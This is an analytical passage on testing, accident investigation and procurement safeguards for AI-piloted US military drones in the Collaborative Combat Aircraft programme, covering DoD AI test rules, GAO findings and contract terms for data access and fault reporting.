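Counting interventions misses dangers that the monitor failed to notice. The aircraft should also record its closest distance to the ground and to other aircraft, every operator takeover, and any disagreement between independent sensors. Each record needs the version numbers of the policy, the monitor and the control station so engineers know which configuration produced it.

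Storing the policy's inputs and commands takes little space. A record of 100 numbers, made 50 times a second, fills about 72 megabytes an hour. Camera images need far more, since 30 one-megabyte images a second would fill 108 gigabytes an hour, so the jet might keep only the images around unusual events. It should also keep a random sample, because a network that gives a wrong output with high confidence may not trigger a recording.

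Air Force programmes already have to check whether fielded aircraft still match the approved configuration, but a learned component can become less safe without failing that check. For example, the landing jets would still pass after moving from a desert base to a rainy coast, even if the component were less safe there.

Engineers can look for this kind of drift by comparing conditions in service with those in the training data. The comparison has to cover combinations of conditions, because the training data might include heavy jets and slow jets but no jet that was both heavy and slow. Even then, it misses anything the sensors do not measure, such as a change in how other pilots fly.

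When engineers find a problem, they can often restrict the aircraft instead of grounding it. They might ban landings on wet runways, increase the distance from other aircraft or reload an earlier software version. Under the Air Force's rules, the programme manager must report a new Serious or High risk to the airworthiness authority, which can replace a type certificate with a more restrictive flight release or withdraw approval. A fault in the learned policy affects every jet, because they all carry the same weights, so inspecting them individually will not identify safe ones. The YFQ-42A fleet stopped flying for about six weeks after a crash while engineers corrected the autopilot.

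### Investigating an accident

The US military services classify accidents by cost and injury. Under thresholds that took effect in October 2019, a Class A mishap causes a death, a permanent total disability or at least $2.5 million in damage. Class B starts at $600,000 and Class C at $60,000, and each also has its own injury threshold. The loss of an $8 million uncrewed jet is Class A, although MIL-STD-882E rates it as only critical. An Air Force programme must tell the airworthiness office about a Class A mishap within 24 hours. A jet that passes 50 feet from a fighter and lands undamaged is in none of these classes, so mishap counts alone would miss it.

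After a serious accident, the Air Force usually holds two inquiries. A safety board tries to prevent similar accidents. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force keeps the board's confidential statements and conclusions out of public reports, disciplinary action and lawsuits. A separate accident investigation board writes a public report. It can use factual evidence from the safety board, such as flight data, but not the confidential statements.

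Confidentiality encourages people to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the safety board's reasoning. With learned software, some of the most important witnesses are the engineers who chose the rewards and the training data. If they explain a bad choice only to the safety board, the public may learn what the jet did without learning why its developers trained it that way. Public reports can include detailed technical information. For example, the published British inquiry into the Watchkeeper WK006 crash gives the formula that the software used to detect a touchdown.

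Major Trent McMullen, who tests AI agents at Eglin Air Force Base, wants to question them after a mission as he would question pilots. An agent trained only to output flight commands does not produce explanations for them. Aerospace America reports that McMullen and other speakers acknowledged that "black-box" models are hard to debrief.

Investigators can put an agent back in a situation it faced in flight, which they cannot do with a pilot. If the jet recorded the policy's inputs, they can run the same version on those inputs, using the same type of computer, and see whether it gives the same command. They also need the policy's stored state from that moment if it has a memory, and the same random numbers if it chooses actions partly at random.

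Suppose a jet turned left into a fighter, and the replay reproduces the turn. The investigators then change one input at a time. Changing the fuel level makes no difference, but moving the fighter's estimated position 100 feet to the right makes the policy turn right instead. If other records show that the sensors misplaced the fighter by 100 feet, the investigators have probably found what triggered the collision. To find out why training produced a policy so sensitive to a small error, they also need the training data and the earlier versions of the policy.

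Developers could add a second program that explains the policy's actions in words. Investigators would have to test its explanations too, because a plausible explanation may have little connection to the calculation that moved the jet. If the program gives low fuel as the reason for the left turn, the replay shows that the explanation is wrong.

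## How defence procurement handles AI guidance

Investigators can replay an AI pilot's decisions only if the air force has the software, the training data and the right to use both. Whether it has those rights depends on the contract it signs. Procurement also determines who tests an aircraft, when production starts and what evidence the companies must hand over.

### Who tests what

The US defence department divides testing into three kinds, which *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes. The report is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

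| Kind of test | Who does it | What it should find out | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Contractors and government | What is wrong with the design, before production or deployment begins | Under secretary for research and engineering |
| Operational | Government | Whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions | DOT&E |
| Live-fire | Government | How well the system survives attack, and how lethal it is | DOT&E |

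The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) writes operational test policy, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate. The services' own test organisations, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, do the flying. DOT&E is part of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, so it does not answer to the service that wants the aircraft.

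None of these tests directly shows whether an aircraft is safe enough. An AI pilot could satisfy operational testers with 100 successful sorties and still, by the rule of three, have a loss rate as high as 3 per cent. Hazard analysis and airworthiness approval do address safety, but they draw on the same test data, so they depend on what the testers choose to measure.

Operational testers have traditionally used the first aircraft off a slow production line, so an air force that orders production before operational testing is following normal practice. The usual safeguard is to run these tests before full-rate production.

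In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. Because the law requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans for major programmes, it can more easily drop other work, such as developing new ways to test AI.

### What the AI testing manual asks for

DOT&E's rules for testing AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December. The manual concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. It therefore suits a network that estimates height from a camera image much better than the dogfighting agents that flew the X-62A. The manual would still cover a CCA as an autonomous system, but apparently not any manoeuvre policy on board that was trained by reinforcement learning. DOT&E would have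 to write the missing procedures while under orders to shrink.

For the learning that it does cover, the manual is fairly strict about data. It distinguishes four sets:

| Data set | Purpose | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check how learning is going and adjust the settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure what the finished model can and cannot do | Yes |
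| Independent test | Measure performance in realistic conditions, including unfamiliar ones | No |

The independent set must not share any items with the other sets. That rule alone would do little for camera images, because consecutive frames are almost identical. A jet landing at 130 knots moves only about 2.2 metres between frames at 30 frames a second. If testers put every tenth frame in the independent set, the network would score well by recognising landings it had already seen. They need to hold back whole landings, and preferably whole runways. The manual also requires the independent data to represent operations and include new kinds of example, which is another reason to hold back data this way.

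The manual also requires testers to examine the model as part of the complete system. They must consider the consequences of an error and whether converting the model for another computer could change its behaviour. They must also assess how well users can predict the system's actions, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. The WK006 crew, for example, did not realise that their drone had registered a landing in mid-air.

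Most of this is performance evidence. The manual's stated aim is to judge effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality, and system safety is one of several factors in judging the first two. Every test strategy must explain how testers will assess safety concerns in critical AI functions, but the manual sets no acceptable failure rate and does not call for a safety case. Its example of a safety concern is harm to "users, equipment, or other systems", which leaves out people on the ground.

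The measures it names can also hide the errors that matter most for safety. Recall, for example, is the share of real objects that a model detects. A network that detects 990 out of 1,000 aircraft has a recall of 99 per cent, whether the ten it missed were five miles away or 500 feet away.

### Required and recommended

The Pentagon also published guidebooks in 2025 on developmental testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. They contain some of its best safety advice. The guidebook on autonomous systems explains STPA, the hazard analysis method that the XQ-58A team used. However, GAO notes that test guidance, unlike policy, is generally not binding, so a programme may choose a different method.

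The manual itself mixes duties with options:

| Evidence | Status |
|---|---|
| Test data that the developers have never seen | Required |
| Testers' access to training data and trained models | Required |
| A strategy for assessing the safety of critical AI functions | Required |
| Criteria for testing again after the system enters service | Required |
| Tracking of safety and instability in the model on its own | Optional: testing "may include" it |
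| Access to software emulations and the company's safety documents | Testers advise on it when the programme writes the contract |
| STPA | Recommended in a guidebook |

Even the required items can change, because DOT&E may approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees. Some flexibility is sensible, since an AI pilot and maintenance-scheduling software don't need the same tests. But the optional items include much of what a safety case would need. A programme could meet every requirement in the manual, record excellent results and still have no argument about how the system would behave in untested conditions.

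### Buying the jet and its AI pilot separately

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme buys the aircraft and the mission autonomy under separate contracts. General Atomics and Anduril won the aircraft contracts, for engineering development and production, on 17 June 2026, according to Airforce Technology's *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software*. DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports that these contracts cover the first three production lots and that the Air Force expects at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

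For the software, the Air Force set up a six-year pool of six companies: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. It chose Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to start work immediately in the first of two six-month rounds of competition.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes after take-off |
| 20 May | The type resumes flying with corrected software |
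| 17 June | The Air Force awards production contracts, four months early |
| 28 September | An official says the choice of mission autonomy is "getting close" |
| Mid-December | The first six-month round is due to end |
| Summer 2027 | The Air Force plans to have named a primary supplier |

The production contracts came ten weeks after the crash and four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that Timothy Helfrich, the officer in charge of the purchase, said the crash was not a factor in the decision to award contracts to two firms. Leaving the crash out of the decision is defensible if engineers fully understood the fault. But a crash is also evidence about how a company develops and checks its software, and four weeks of flying could add little evidence that the correction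 worked.

Helfrich also said in September that the software choice was close, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. He was probably referring to the end of the first round, when the Air Force plans to cut the three suppliers to one or two. As of early December, the Air Force does not appear to have announced a choice.

The published criteria for choosing and paying software suppliers include little about safety. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) reports that the Air Force picked the first three suppliers for their ability to meet its schedule and cost demands. It will pay the full licence fee only if a supplier "provides a combat capability aligned with warfighter needs and feedback". Paying for useful results is a good idea, but the fee as described rewards performance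 rather than safety. The unpublished contracts may include safety conditions.

The competition cannot measure rare accidents. Suppose one supplier's software would crash a jet on average once every 1,000 flight hours and another's once every 10,000, and each flies 100 hours during a six-month round. The first has about a 10 per cent chance of a crash and the second about 1 per cent. Nine times out of ten, neither would crash, and the judges would see no sign that one was ten times safer. To tell them apart, the judges would need to compare more frequent events, such as interventions by the collision monitor or breaches of minimum distance in simulation.

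Companies competing for the contract have a strong incentive to publicise new abilities. In November, Shield AI announced that its software had "achieved two firsts" for the programme in three weeks, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*. The firsts were the F-22 and formation flights in October.

### What a shared interface can guarantee

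The two purchases are compatible because all six suppliers must follow a government-owned interface standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) reports that, in flight tests, the standard allowed one company's software to hand control of a jet to another's.

This arrangement has safety benefits. If one supplier's software proves dangerous, the Air Force can replace it without scrapping the aircraft. Testers can also run two suppliers' software through the same scenarios and investigate any differences in behaviour.

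The U.S. Air Force goes further, presenting the tests as demonstrating that mission software "can be decoupled from specific vehicle hardware". This is true of the interface, because a jet can receive and interpret commands from any supplier's software, but whether a command is safe still depends on the jet.

Suppose a policy trained on a jet that can turn at 6 g moves to one that can manage only 4 g. The radius of a level turn is

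r = v² / (g√(n² − 1))

where v is the speed, n is how many g the jet pulls and g is 9.81 m/s². At 250 metres a second, the first jet turns in a radius of about 1,080 metres and the second in about 1,650. If the policy still waits until an obstacle is 1,200 metres ahead before it commands a right-angle turn, the first jet misses and the second hits. Both jets received a correctly formatted command and carried it out as well as they could.

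Tests on stand-in aircraft have a similar limit. Boeing has been developing software that lets crewed aircraft coordinate with the MQ-25, the US Navy's carrier-based tanker drone. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that the company first tried the software on two propeller aircraft, a Beechcraft 1900D and a King Air, which exchanged commands over a military data link. The test was a cheap way to find faults in the messages, but it could not show how the MQ-25, a jet much larger than the 1900D that stood in for it, would respond to them.

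By June 2026, Anduril's jet had carried mission software from Anduril and Shield AI, while General Atomics' jet had carried only Collins's, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Air Force Goes Split Buy*. These are three of the six possible pairings of jet and supplier. If the Air Force chose one supplier for both jets and accepted a new version every six months, it would have to approve 24 configurations over the six-year contract.

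### Who owns the safety argument

Each company can make a safety case for its own product, but someone has to argue that the combination is safe. For a CCA, the evidence is in several hands:

| Claim | Who has most of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The jet carries out every command it accepts, without losing control | The aircraft's manufacturer |
| The mission autonomy commands only manoeuvres that are safe for this jet | The software supplier, using the manufacturer's data |
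| Both sides interpret every message in the same way | The Air Force, which owns the interface |
| The jet stays clear of the crewed fighters it flies with | Nobody, until the Air Force tests the combination |

The Air Force is the obvious organisation to take responsibility for the whole safety argument. It chose which companies' products to pair and controls the interface between them, and its airworthiness rules require the programme's chief engineer to collect the evidence. No public document appears to set out how the CCA programme divides this work, or who pays when a fault lies between two companies' products.

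If a single prime contractor supplied the jet and all its software, the Air Force could require that contractor to produce the complete safety case and correct any fault. The Air Force would also depend on that contractor for every later change. Buying the jet and software separately avoids this dependence, but the Air Force then needs enough engineers of its own to do the work a prime contractor would have done.

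Competition makes it awkward for companies to share evidence. Anduril builds the FQ-44A and competes with Shield AI to supply the jet's mission autonomy software. Shield AI needs an accurate model of how the jet flies to train a policy for it, and Anduril is the best source of that model. General Atomics is also in the software pool, so Collins could one day depend on a competitor in the same way. The Air Force can reduce the problem by obtaining the flight models itself and giving every supplier the same version. It can also check the models against flight recordings, which a company might be less eager to do for a rival.

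If a jet broke up in a hard turn, the software supplier might say that the software's command was within the permitted range, and the manufacturer might say that no sensible pilot would have given that command at the aircraft's weight. Both could be right, in which case the fault would be in how the permitted range was set.

### What GAO found

Between August 2023 and December 2025, GAO examined the Pentagon's testing policies and the documents of eight weapon programmes. It compared them with practices that leading companies use to develop products quickly. These companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, seek user feedback throughout and use digital twins (virtual copies of a product).

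The policies for software purchases and urgent needs contained some of these practices. The policies for major programmes and for the faster "middle tier" route largely did not, although those two account for most spending on weapon systems. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

These findings concern speed and efficiency rather than the safety of AI, but they still apply to it. If testers join a programme after the company has designed its AI pilot, the data they need may not have been recorded, or the contract may give them no access to the simulator. Testers who help to write the contract can ask for both the data and the access.

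GAO also disputes the common complaint that testing delays programmes. In its view, a difficult test is usually a sign that the plan was unrealistic from the beginning.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) covered 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. The middle-tier route should take no more than five years, but 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technology between 2018 and 2025. Of eight programmes still on it, seven had technologies that needed further development. GAO recommended that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

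The recommendation is hard to apply to an AI pilot. A radar can be considered mature once it has worked in realistic conditions and its design has stopped changing, but a learned policy that has flown dozens of successful sorties may change completely with the next round of training. A programme office would need to judge how the policy is trained and checked, as well as its latest version.

The assessment has an entry for the MQ-25 but none for the CCA, so Congress and the public have no regular independent account of the CCA programme where they would normally look for one. Most programmes in the assessment also reported workforce problems, and most were not replacing staff who left. A shortage of government engineers is a safety problem as well as an administrative one for a programme that has chosen to combine several companies' products itself.

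### The case for moving fast

The Pentagon has good reason to be impatient. GAO found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. An AI pilot developed over 12 years would enter service with tactics learned against aircraft and missiles that opponents had since replaced.

In November 2025, the Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum to speed up the whole acquisition system. According to GAO, it calls for better test facilities, a more adaptable approach to testing, simpler requirements and less oversight of tests. GAO had finished its draft months earlier and did not assess how the changes would affect the problems it had found.

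Some of these aims would help safety too. Better ranges and simulators let testers try more situations in the same time, and an adaptable plan lets them follow up a surprising result. But reducing oversight saves time whether or not the tests are good, and DOT&E's independence is most useful when a service is in a hurry.

The Air Force also argues that the right time to take risks is during development, when an uncrewed jet can crash on an empty range. The YFQ-42A loss fits this argument well, since a programme that never lost a prototype might have tested too gently.

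However, crashing prototypes is a cheap way to find common faults but not rare ones. Suppose one fault destroys a jet every 50 flights and another every 10,000. Prototypes that make 500 flights in total are almost certain to reveal the first fault, but have only about a 5 per cent chance of revealing the second. A fleet of 150 jets, each making 100 flights a year, would then lose one or two jets a year to the second fault, and by then they would be flying in formation with crewed fighters. Taking more risks with prototypes does not reveal the rare fault sooner unless testers deliberately search for it.

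### Faults found after production begins

Early production seems to add little to the cost of correcting a software fault like the one in the YFQ-42A's autopilot, because copying a corrected version onto 150 jets costs little more than copying it onto one. The usual objection, that a fault found late costs more to correct because the air force has to modify every aircraft it has already built, is therefore fairly weak for such faults.

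The case for finding failures before production is stronger when the best fix is new equipment. A team that cannot make a network reliable on wet runways may need to add a second kind of height sensor, and a team that wants a more capable monitor may need a faster computer. If the new sensor costs $200,000 per aircraft to buy and fit, modifying four prototypes costs $800,000, while modifying 150 production jets costs $30 million.

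The Pentagon requested $996.5 million for the programme in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Even $30 million is only about 3 per cent of that, and the Air Force could reasonably accept the cost if production a year earlier has real military value.

The effect on later decisions is more serious. Engineers can recommend a new sensor and wait for it when there are only four prototypes, but once 150 jets are in squadrons, the same recommendation means grounding a fleet that commanders have included in their plans. There will be a temptation to choose a cheaper remedy, such as a warning in the manual or another restriction on where the jet may fly. The XQ-58A team faced a small version of this problem when its hazard analysis came too late to change the design.

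The MQ-25 is following a similar schedule. It first flew in April 2026, and the Navy ordered the first low-rate production batch on 24 September. Defense Daily reports that on 6 October the aircraft retracted its landing gear automatically for the first time, which its remote pilots had previously commanded by hand. Low-rate production limits how many aircraft a fault found late can affect. The CCA contracts could give similar protection if the Air Force made each production lot depend on specified safety evidence, but it has published no such conditions.

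Outsiders will find it hard to judge the next stage. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release "limited details" after the Emerald Flag exercise in December and would not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes beforehand. Secrecy about tactics is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell a pass from a failure when a service names its criteria only after a test, or never. An independent office such as DOT&E can hold the service to criteria agreed in private, if it still has the staff.

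### Approval left until the end

Leaving safety evidence until late in a programme can be expensive. In 2013 Germany cancelled Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone based on the American Global Hawk, because of the cost of airworthiness approval. It had already spent more than €500 million, and the defence ministry expected approval to cost up to €600 million more, though the manufacturers disputed this estimate.

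Germany bought Euro Hawk, a large drone, before it knew what approval would require. The aircraft would have shared European airspace with airliners, but it lacked an automatic system for avoiding them. Although these difficulties did not come from learned software, the procurement lesson also applies to AI guidance.

The US Air Force is less exposed to this failure, since it approves its own aircraft and can restrict them to military ranges. A foreign buyer of an FQ-42A or FQ-44A would be closer to Germany's position. Its own authority would have to judge a jet built by one American company and flown by another's software, and might ask for training records that neither contract required anyone to provide. A buyer can avoid this by agreeing with its authority on what evidence is needed before signing, and by making payment conditional on receiving that evidence.

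### Contract terms that would help

The manual gives contract writers a good starting list. It recommends that testers help the programme manager seek access to the developer's computing environment, training and validation data, trained models and training settings, as well as safety documents, software emulations and interface descriptions.

An AI pilot trained by reinforcement learning generates its own experience as it trains, so the simulator and reward function matter more than any stored data. The contract should require the supplier to deliver a working simulator that government engineers can alter. If they can only watch the supplier's demonstrations, they cannot add conditions the supplier left out, such as drizzle, sensor delay or an unusual formation. The supplier should also deliver every version of the policy that flew, with the rewards and training settings that produced it.

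Suppliers will object that these are their most valuable secrets, which is a fair concern for a company competing against five others. The contract can limit access to named government engineers, forbid them to pass the material to rivals, and place the most sensitive parts with a neutral third party. However, every software supplier should have the aircraft's flight model.

The Air Force needs the right to test a guidance system as well as inspect it. It should be able to run any delivered version in scenarios that the supplier has not seen, on either aircraft, as often as it likes. It should also be free to hire outsiders to look for failures, as Boeing did when it gave its taxiing network to researchers at Berkeley. Licence terms that charged for each run or restricted publication within government would discourage the long searches that find rare faults.

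The duty to report failures should cover near misses, interventions by the monitor, operator takeovers and unexplained manoeuvres as well as crashes, because they all provide useful evidence. It should also cover events in company tests and on other customers' aircraft. The contract has to define each type of event, because a supplier and an air force may disagree in good faith about what counts as a near miss.

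Reporting also has to be in the supplier's interest. Suppose reporting a fault would cost a company $1 million because the correction would delay a payment. If the Air Force had a 10 per cent chance of discovering the fault on its own, a company that cared only about money would keep quiet unless the penalty for concealment exceeded $10 million. If automatically receiving the raw recordings from every flight raised that chance to 50 per cent, a penalty of just over $2 million would be enough. The recordings would also help to settle disputes like the one over Shield AI's internal mishap reports.

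The Air Force already withholds part of the licence fee until the software is useful in combat. It could withhold another part until the supplier has delivered its safety evidence and answered the testers' objections. It should not reduce the fee merely because a company reports a fault, since that would discourage the reports it needs.

All these rights have to outlast the competition. The Air Force may replace its primary supplier several times in six years, and a company that has lost the work has little reason to keep old simulators running or explain an old policy. Jets may still be flying with that company's software, and accident investigators may need it long afterwards. The Air Force should therefore secure a complete copy before making the final payment.
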